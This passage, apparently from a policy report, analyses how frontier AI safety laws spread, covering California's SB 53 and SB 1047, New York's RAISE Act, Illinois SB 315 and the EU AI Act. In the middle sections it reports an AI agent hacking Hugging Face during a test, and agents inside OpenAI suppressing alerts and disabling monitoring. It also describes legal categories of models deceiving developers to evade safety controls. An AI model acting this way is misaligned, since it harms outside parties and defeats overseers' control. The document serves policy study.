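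California's adoption should attract more notice than most, because respondents were more accurate about populous and liberal states. They were no more accurate about neighboring states. These differences matter less for legislators, whose staff can look up any state's laws. Legislators are more likely to lack evidence about what the laws have achieved.

### The spread of data breach laws

Every state eventually adopted an earlier kind of disclosure rule, the data breach notification law, which requires organizations that lose people's personal data to tell those people. California's took effect in July 2003, but the idea spread quickly only after February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals had obtained personal records from it. The company first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After an outcry, it notified more than 100,000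 people elsewhere. Around 20 states passed laws that year, 45 had them by 2009, and Alabama and South Dakota were the last, in 2018.

Good evidence on harm came much later, in 2011, when Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti published an analysis of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States had adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, from 2008, had found no statistically significant effect.

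Most states therefore adopted these laws before anyone could show that they reduced identity theft. But other states could see compliance, because Californians had received letters and their own residents had not. This made the benefit of a law obvious even to people who knew nothing about its effect on crime.

When a developer posts its framework online to comply with California's SB 53, people in Ohio can read it too. Ohio therefore gains little by requiring the same document, so making compliance visible could slow adoption. Confidential incident reports have the opposite effect, because a state needs its own law to be sure of receiving them.

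### How long it would take to detect an effect

The breach researchers had hundreds of thousands of complaints a year to work with. Catastrophes are so rare that even a very effective rule would be hard to recognize. Suppose a rule cuts the chance of a catastrophe in a jurisdiction from 1% a year to 0.5%, and a researcher compares places that have the rule with places that don't. If *p*₁ is the chance without the rule and *p*₂ the chance with it, the number of observations needed in each group is approximately

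(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table applies the formula to the catastrophe and two outcomes that are more common.

| Outcome | Without the rule | With the rule | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
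| A catastrophe in a given year | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 jurisdiction-years |
| A developer has a serious incident in a given year | 20% | 10% | About 200 developer-years |
| A developer publishes a safety framework | 40% | 90% | About ten developers |

If 25 states had the rule and 25 did not, collecting 4,700 jurisdiction-years for each group would take almost 190 years. In that time, the states without the rule would suffer about 47 catastrophes and the others about 23. A researcher could detect the rise in published frameworks within a year. However, the formula is rough for such small groups, and an exact test would need several more developers.

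Even 190 years is optimistic, because the calculation treats each state as a separate test. All the states use the same few companies' models, so watching fifty states for one year is closer to one observation than to fifty.

Comparing the number of incidents before and after a law can also mislead, because models change over the same period. If more capable models double the risk while the law halves it, the number of incidents stays the same and the law appears useless.

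It is also hard to tell whether SB 53 is the reason developers publish safety documents. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, and many did so before the law took effect. The law may have kept some of them from stopping, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

### What SB 53 makes public

California's legislature hoped that SB 53 would produce evidence for later decisions. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to implement the law, describes the dilemma behind this approach. Governments that regulate too early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives officials a role in checking it.

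Other governments can see only some of this evidence. The table draws on the statute's text on Counsel Stack, an analysis from the California Legislature, and summaries by ZwillGen and in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

| Information | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer's safety framework | The public | Review at least once a year; new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
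| Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the time the developer makes the model available to others |
| Report of a critical safety incident | State officials | Within 15 days of discovery, with a 24-hour warning to the relevant authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| Summary of risks from a large developer's internal use of its models | State officials | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
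| Official summary of incidents | The public, without company names | Yearly from January 1, 2027 |
| Official summary of whistleblower reports | The public, without names | Yearly from January 1, 2027 |
| Official assessment of new evidence on AI | The legislature | By January 1, 2027, then yearly |

Even the public documents may have gaps, because companies can redact what they consider trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Individual incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share the incident and whistleblower reports with the federal government, the governor, the legislature or "appropriate state agencies", but other states are not on the list.

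The yearly incident summary must combine reports and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name may not hide its identity. If the state reported that one model deceived its developer during a test of laboratory robots, experts might quickly work out which company was running that test. If officials therefore wrote only that "one incident involved deception", another state would learn very little about how to prevent the next one.

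Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Suppose developers have 100 serious incidents a year and voluntarily disclose 20. If a law cuts the true number to 50 but gets companies to report 40, the public count doubles even though there are fewer incidents. The researchers who studied breach laws avoided this problem by counting consumers' complaints of identity theft instead of the breaches companies reported.

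Evidence can emerge outside the official system, as it did in the most prominent AI incident of 2026. In July, the public learned that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company noticed the attack and disclosed it. OpenAI then found that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

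SB 53 may not have required a report. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law's critical safety incidents include a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A break-in that injures nobody could therefore go unreported unless it involves that kind of deception, even though near misses are common enough for regulators to learn from them before a disaster.

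California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack. The lawsuit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, and Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His complaint says the full extent of the risk is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major lab faces the same challenge.

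If California's own attorney general can't tell how large the risk is, officials in other states are unlikely to know. But the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure shows that companies can publish evidence about safety, although they have less reason to do so voluntarily if it may help someone sue them.

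The attack did change what people wanted from the law. OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom's expert panel recommended reporting more kinds of incidents, and within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Volden's welfare study, states abandoned policies that visibly failed. Here, OpenAI and the panel asked for a stronger law, perhaps because people blamed the company or gaps in the law more than the idea of disclosure.

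### Evidence of safety or evidence of paperwork

Supporters think disclosure requirements will help governments learn. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a "continuous feedback loop". But the quarterly summaries go only to California's officials, so much of this feedback will not reach legislators in other states.

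Critics can object that the part of a safety rule other governments can see consists of paperwork. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents to comply with AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found some of the documents very vague. Google used one brief statement for generative AI services ranging from advertising to phones. Counting compliant companies would make the law look successful, even though readers learned little about the data.

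Safety frameworks contain more detail, but they often leave companies free to decide what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. In many frameworks, companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate", so an outsider can't tell whether they have broken their promises.

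SB 53 could encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promises to test every model for 40 hours before release clearly violates its framework if it stops after 30. A violation would be much harder to show if the company had promised only "appropriate testing."

Frameworks also change in ways readers can easily miss. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and compared the changes with each company's own account of them. Under a strict standard, 64% of the material changes were silent, meaning the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which counted a change as silent only if the account did not mention that general type of commitment at all, 30% were. Three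 quarters of all the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%).

An AI system did the first round of this coding and Zhu reviewed part of it. No other person coded the commitments independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks but not to list them, so a company can give a truthful reason for a revision without drawing attention to the promise it dropped.

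Older versions may also disappear. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main safety policy, lists the changes made over four versions. But Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them, so readers could not check the list against the earlier texts.

Outsiders know least about what developers do with models before releasing them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that companies increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight and little guidance on what to disclose. If one company's quarterly summary describes its safeguards and another's lists only test scores, even California's officials will struggle to compare them.

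These disclosures can help another state write a better law, even though the objection is right that they provide little evidence of whether the law reduces harm. A legislator who reads Zhu's results could require companies to list every change and keep old versions online. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. When a company says that a stronger commitment is impractical, legislators may be able to point to a competitor that has already made it.

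This kind of learning concerns how to run a disclosure rule, which may be enough for states that already want one. It is less likely to persuade doubtful states. In the Harvard experiment with city and county officials, a large effect raised the chance of a recommendation far more than any other feature, but no effect size is available for any frontier law.

Independent audits could make compliance more visible by checking whether developers ran the tests they promised. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors may avoid harsh findings if they depend on companies for future work. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators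 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would give other governments more reason to trust the findings.

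## Why did disclosure duties for frontier models pass in three states after a stricter bill failed?

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish how they manage the same risks. New York and Illinois then passed laws that follow SB 53 closely. The two California bills are easier to compare than most pairs of AI bills because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both and Newsom decided on both, but they still differ in many ways.

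### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and to some expensive modified versions. The bill's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to secure the model against theft before training began, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it.

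The stricter bill would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire independent auditors every year.

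Other provisions would have created work for the state and for companies that don't develop AI. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, according to Newsom's veto message. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities and be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California State Assembly.

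According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $500 million on computing could have owed up to $50 million and then up to $150 million. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the attorney general could fine a careless developer only if its carelessness led to critical harm. Otherwise, a court could order the developer to change its conduct.

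The legislature passed the bill anyway, and business groups urged Newsom to veto it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened the state's position as the industry's global center.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model that people use only for basic tasks. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and that could change as it did.

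Some of these objections also apply to SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialized model has no duties. SB 53 is also harder to update, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, while SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027.

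Newsom probably didn't veto SB 1047 mainly because of its size threshold, since he signed SB 53, which also had one. The bills differed more in what they required of developers and in the evidence their supporters could cite. In his veto message, Newsom also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests he worried about driving them away.

### A report and a narrower bill

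Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025, their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended more public information about developers' safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events, but it did not endorse any bill. It also argued that evidence includes simulations, modeling and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened, which made it easier to justify a law before any disaster.

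The report let Newsom sign a law on frontier models without contradicting his veto, because he had asked for an evidence-based approach and experts he had chosen had now provided one. Supporters also used the report to justify SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a coalition including the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, matched each main part of the bill to a recommendation in the report.

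Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, five months before the final report. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May. The Assembly then added the frontier disclosure duties and passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill probably lost some Senate votes because of the new duties, although other changes over the summer could also have contributed.

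The reported Assembly votes are a poor measure of the difference in support for the two bills. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* reported a vote of 41 to 9 for SB 1047, but that may have been an early count. The Senate's analysts first recorded the SB 53 vote as 45 to 7, and the final count had 59 votes in favor.

SB 53 also became less demanding on its way through the legislature. In August 2025 it still required yearly independent audits, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the text that passed in September did not require them.

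The Senate's analysts listed 48 supporters of the bill, including unions, AI safety groups and the University of California, and eight opponents, all business or technology associations. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill, according to the California State Assembly. In a letter, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that "catastrophic risk" was too vague, that companies would have to plan for far-fetched misuse, and that publishing details of a model's risks could help attackers. It also criticized a $100 million cost threshold that isn't in the final law, so at least part of the letter concerned an earlier draft.

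### Duties that companies had already accepted

Many developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed. A typical framework names abilities that would make a model dangerous, describes tests for them, and commits the company to certain safeguards if a model has those abilities. OpenAI's, for example, treats a model as high-risk if it could help a novice create a known biological threat, and the company says it will not release such a model without sufficient safeguards.

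METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the practice of publishing safety frameworks to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Eleven of those frameworks covered the security of the model, nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

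SB 53 required the largest developers to publish frameworks. The legislature found that major developers already did so voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The list omits conditions for halting development, so some companies had already promised more than the law requires.

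The law does go beyond the voluntary system. It requires incident reports, sets fines for violating a framework, prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and makes large developers give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

Very few companies have to make these disclosures. When New York was considering its bill, MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers the bill would cover. All five are on METR's list. A high-risk AI law like Colorado's covers far more businesses.

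The laws also require little administrative work. Officials collect documents, review incidents and write yearly summaries, but they don't approve models or decide how safe a model must be. California's Justice Department estimated its costs at about $2 million a year for eight staff positions and outside consultants. It made that estimate when it expected to handle the incident reports, a job the final law gives to the Office of Emergency Services.

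SB 53 has a highly technical subject, but it regulates relatively few companies and gives officials relatively little work. Because what it requires is similar to what companies already do, they have less reason to oppose it, but it is also less likely to improve safety.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had a frontier law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows how much stricter that version was. Like SB 1047, it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million in computing.

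Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. A researcher who records only the first signature would date New York's adoption to December, although most of the text that will apply from 2027 comes from the March amendments.

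The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* removes the ban on risky releases and copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties. It even copies a cross-reference that no longer works. SB 53 keeps companies' reports on internal use confidential by citing the section that requires them. New York's drafters moved that requirement to a different section, but their confidentiality clause still cites the section corresponding to California's. This error is strong evidence that they worked from SB 53 itself rather than from a model common to both.

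New York's statute differs slightly from California's, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' frameworks as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That wording could make vague frameworks harder to defend. New York also shortened California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, raised the maximum fine for repeat violations, and left out California's whistleblower protections. It created an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that can add reporting requirements.

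### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill making technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. A floor amendment later replaced the entire text. The Senate passed the new version on May 21, 2026, and the legislature completed passage on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill took 16 months from introduction to passage, but for part of that time it had nothing to do with AI.

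Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 6. The Daily Herald reported that he signed it on a Monday, which matches July 6.

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines parts of both earlier laws. It follows California's wording on frameworks and whistleblowers, and New York's on fines, the 72-hour deadline and developer fees. The table compares it with the other three texts.

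| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Companies with the most duties | All developers of these models | Those with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from certain causes | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
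| Main duties | Take reasonable care, be able to shut models down, release none that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and model reports; follow the framework | Same as SB 53, but with a detailed framework | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Grounds for a fine | Carelessness that leads to critical harm | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus missing audits |
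| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

The three enacted laws do not make developers liable simply because a catastrophe occurs. A company that published an honest framework, followed it and reported incidents on time would owe no fine under these laws even if its model caused thousands of deaths, though victims might still sue under other laws.

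MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* mentions a delay until 2028 only for audits, but the Illinois statute also delays the duty to publish a framework until then. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts from January 1, 2027, and the statute sets no later date for model reports or incident reports. Illinois will therefore require summaries of the risk assessments that companies make under their frameworks a year before it requires the frameworks themselves. This mismatch should matter little in practice because California already requires frameworks.

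California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates, in almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless lists this requirement among the provisions that go beyond California's.

The main addition is the yearly audit. The auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

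Much of Illinois's audit requirement seems to come from California's SB 1047. Both texts require auditors to assess a developer's "internal controls, including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel". They also require the lead auditor's signature and make companies keep the full report for five years after they stop offering the model. The wording may have reached Illinois through another bill, since SB 53 had an audit requirement in August 2025 and an early New York bill had one too. Either way, part of a vetoed bill became law in another state two years later, and a study that recorded only enacted laws would not show its origin.

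### Whether the audits slowed passage

*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that the Illinois Senate approved SB 315 by 52 to 5, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. SB 53 had only two sponsors, both Democrats. There is no sign that the audit requirement in SB 315 delayed the bill or greatly reduced its support.

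But the audits may have been easier to accept in Illinois than in California. Developers already had to prepare for two similar laws, so most of SB 315 required little new work. They also had until 2028 to find auditors. MultiState reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, backed the Illinois effort. The company described matching state laws as "reverse federalism", a way for states to create a national standard when Congress doesn't. A developer that wants one set of rules everywhere may accept an extra duty to get a third law with the same definitions.

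Legislators removed the audit requirement from California's SB 53 in the last weeks before it passed, and New York's bill lost its audit requirement too. Supporters probably wouldn't have given up audits in both states if audits had no effect on a bill's chances. Audits may have been a serious obstacle in the first state but only a minor one by the third, once developers had accepted the rest of the law.

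Adding an audit requirement may even have helped SB 315 pass. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* calls it the first of its kind in the country, but without the audit requirement it would have been the third.

Illinois and New York also brought back parts of SB 1047 that California had dropped. If a developer discovers that a model has deceived it to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, California gives it 15 days to report this. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require a report within three days, as SB 1047 did, so a company that operates in all three states will have to meet the shorter deadline. New York's act also banned risky releases when Hochul first signed it, but the amendments removed that ban about three months later. None of the three laws now contains such a ban or SB 1047's shutdown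 requirement.

### Frontier bills in other states

MultiState counts only a handful of frontier bills each session among thousands of state bills on AI. When Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills that combined published safety protocols with yearly audits. SB 53 was not yet law, so neither state got the basic idea from it. California's adoption of SB 53 changed which version they passed, and perhaps how soon.

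SB 1047 probably influenced some of these early proposals. The opening findings of one frontier bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeat SB 1047's almost word for word, with "Californians" changed to "Illinoisans". Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

The Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025 that Michigan legislators had introduced a frontier-model proposal, and Massachusetts legislators have also considered one. Neither state had enacted such a law by October 2026, when AEI reviewed the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. Michigan and Massachusetts are useful comparisons because a bill's features cannot fully explain why it passed if similar bills stalled elsewhere.

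### Rating the two California bills

The ratings below are from the viewpoint of a governor who thinks the risks are serious but does not want AI companies to leave the state. Like the earlier ratings of AI rules, they are judgments rather than measurements.

| Attribute | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | High: could stop a dangerous release | Medium: reveals risks and punishes broken promises, but can't stop a release |
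| Compatibility | Low: new legal duties before training, and a new state board | High: builds on companies' frameworks and the governor's own report |
| Complexity | High: someone must decide which risks are unreasonable | Medium: a technical subject, but few companies and mostly paperwork |
| Trialability | Low: companies that leave the state may not come back | Medium: companies had tried out frameworks voluntarily, but the law has no expiry date |
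| Observability | Medium: redacted safety protocols and audit reports would have been public | Low to medium: frameworks are public, but incident reports are confidential and there are no audits |

SB 53, the bill that passed, does better on compatibility, complexity and trialability. SB 1047 does better on relative advantage and observability, which should have helped it according to Rogers' theory. Newsom may have cared more about cost and familiarity than about how much the law would achieve, or the attributes may have had little to do with his decision.

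The veto of the stricter bill and the signing of SB 53 can't show which of SB 53's three better attributes mattered. Any one, any two or all three could explain the different outcomes, which makes seven possibilities. SB 53 also had lower fines, an expert report behind it and the support of a frontier developer. With six possible causes, there are 63 possible combinations (2⁶ − 1), all of which fit the two outcomes equally well.

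New York and Illinois add less evidence than two more adoptions normally would, because legislators copied their laws from SB 53 and the attributes are nearly the same. The most informative difference is Illinois's audit requirement, which made the law more burdensome without visibly slowing its adoption, but OpenAI's support and the delayed start could explain that.

Rating bills after the fact creates another problem, because anyone who knows that SB 53 passed in three states will tend to see it as simple and familiar. During the 2025 debate, the coalition behind SB 53 called it a "low-burden" system, while the Chamber of Progress thought it demanded an "impractical" level of planning and documentation. Legislators who trusted the coalition therefore thought they were voting on a much simpler bill than those who trusted the Chamber did. To find out whether complexity affected their votes,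 researchers would have needed to ask them before the bill passed.

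## Do the same features matter when rules spread between countries?

The European Union can change what AI companies do abroad even if no other government copies its laws. A company that sells hiring software in Paris and Toronto may find it cheaper to make one version that meets EU rules than to maintain two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call it a de facto effect when companies choose to apply EU rules elsewhere, and a de jure effect when other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

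The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced both companies and governments outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite research finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to move it to another service. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had already adopted similar rules.

Only the de jure effect is policy diffusion, but the de facto effect can lead to it. Companies that already follow EU rules everywhere lose little if another government adopts them, and they may lobby for such a law because it puts the same costs on local competitors. This has often happened with American rules, especially California's, but Siegmann and Anderljung know of only one EU regulation, on environmental management, for which researchers have demonstrated it. Governments may also copy EU laws because they expect them to be well written, because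 the EU promotes them in international bodies, or because the EU makes them a condition of trade.

### One version or two

A company that stays in the EU market has to decide what to sell elsewhere. In Siegmann and Anderljung's model, it sells the EU version everywhere if

*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F* − *D*

*R*₁ is what the EU version would earn outside the EU, and *V*₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. *R*₂ and *V*₂ are the same amounts for a separate non-EU version. *F* is the fixed cost of making that version meet other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two products.

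Suppose the EU version would earn €97 million abroad and cost €2 million to keep compliant, leaving €95 million. A separate version would earn €100 million, with €1 million each in running and fixed costs, leaving €98 million before the cost of maintaining two products. The company will sell the EU version everywhere if that cost is more than €3 million.

A rule about how to train a model may force a company to develop two separate versions from an early stage, which makes *D* large. A notice that customers are talking to a machine is one line of text, so a company can easily leave it out in other countries.

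Complexity can therefore hinder or help a rule's spread. Studies of US states suggest that legislatures are slower to adopt complicated rules, but a rule that changes the core of a product is more likely to spread through companies, as long as it doesn't cost much to keep following.

### Predictions from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The table compares their main predictions with later events.

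| Part of the AI Act | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for medical devices, machinery and toys | Companies likely to apply them worldwide | Duties start in August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for software that hires or manages workers | Companies may apply them worldwide | Duties start in December 2027 |
| High-risk duties as a model for other governments | Plausible, and perhaps the act's most important effect | South Korea passed a much lighter version, and a similar Brazilian bill stalled |
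| Notices and labels for chatbots and synthetic content | Some companies likely to use them worldwide; effect on governments unclear | South Korea requires similar labels |
| Models that serve many purposes | Some companies likely to comply worldwide | Developers follow similar practices in Europe and the US, but many began before the EU required them |
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | Little effect on most companies; effect on governments unclear | The Brazilian bill also bans some uses |

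They were right that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the act. They also doubted that American rules would spread instead, because they expected US law to be less strict than the EU's. But at least one American number has spread. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lasted only until January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and South Korea and several US states now use the same figure.

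These predictions are hard to prove wrong. Many contain words such as "perhaps" or "plausibly", and the most specific ones concern duties for high-risk AI systems that no company has had to follow yet.

### A law that wasn't ready

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Borg Bugeja (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*, explains that companies did not yet have the technical standards, official guidance and fully working national authorities they needed. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

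The Commission wanted the duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that this support was ready, with a final deadline in case it never was. The EU's governments and Parliament agreed on fixed dates instead. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Update* gives them as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products. The agreement also moved the deadline for national regulatory sandboxes to August 2027.

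Most of the act's complexity remains. Companies with up to 750 employees get some relief from registration and documentation, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*. But *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

The EU adopted a broad law despite its complexity, but that complexity delayed the law's implementation. Colorado removed the hardest requirements from its law, while the EU mostly postponed its own.

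The delay also makes the results harder to observe. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates do not have to comply unless their makers change them significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply from the end of 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the act, that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. A researcher could compare systems launched just before and just after that date, but companies may rush their riskiest products out early. The later systems would then look safer even if the duties had no effect.

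### South Korea starts first

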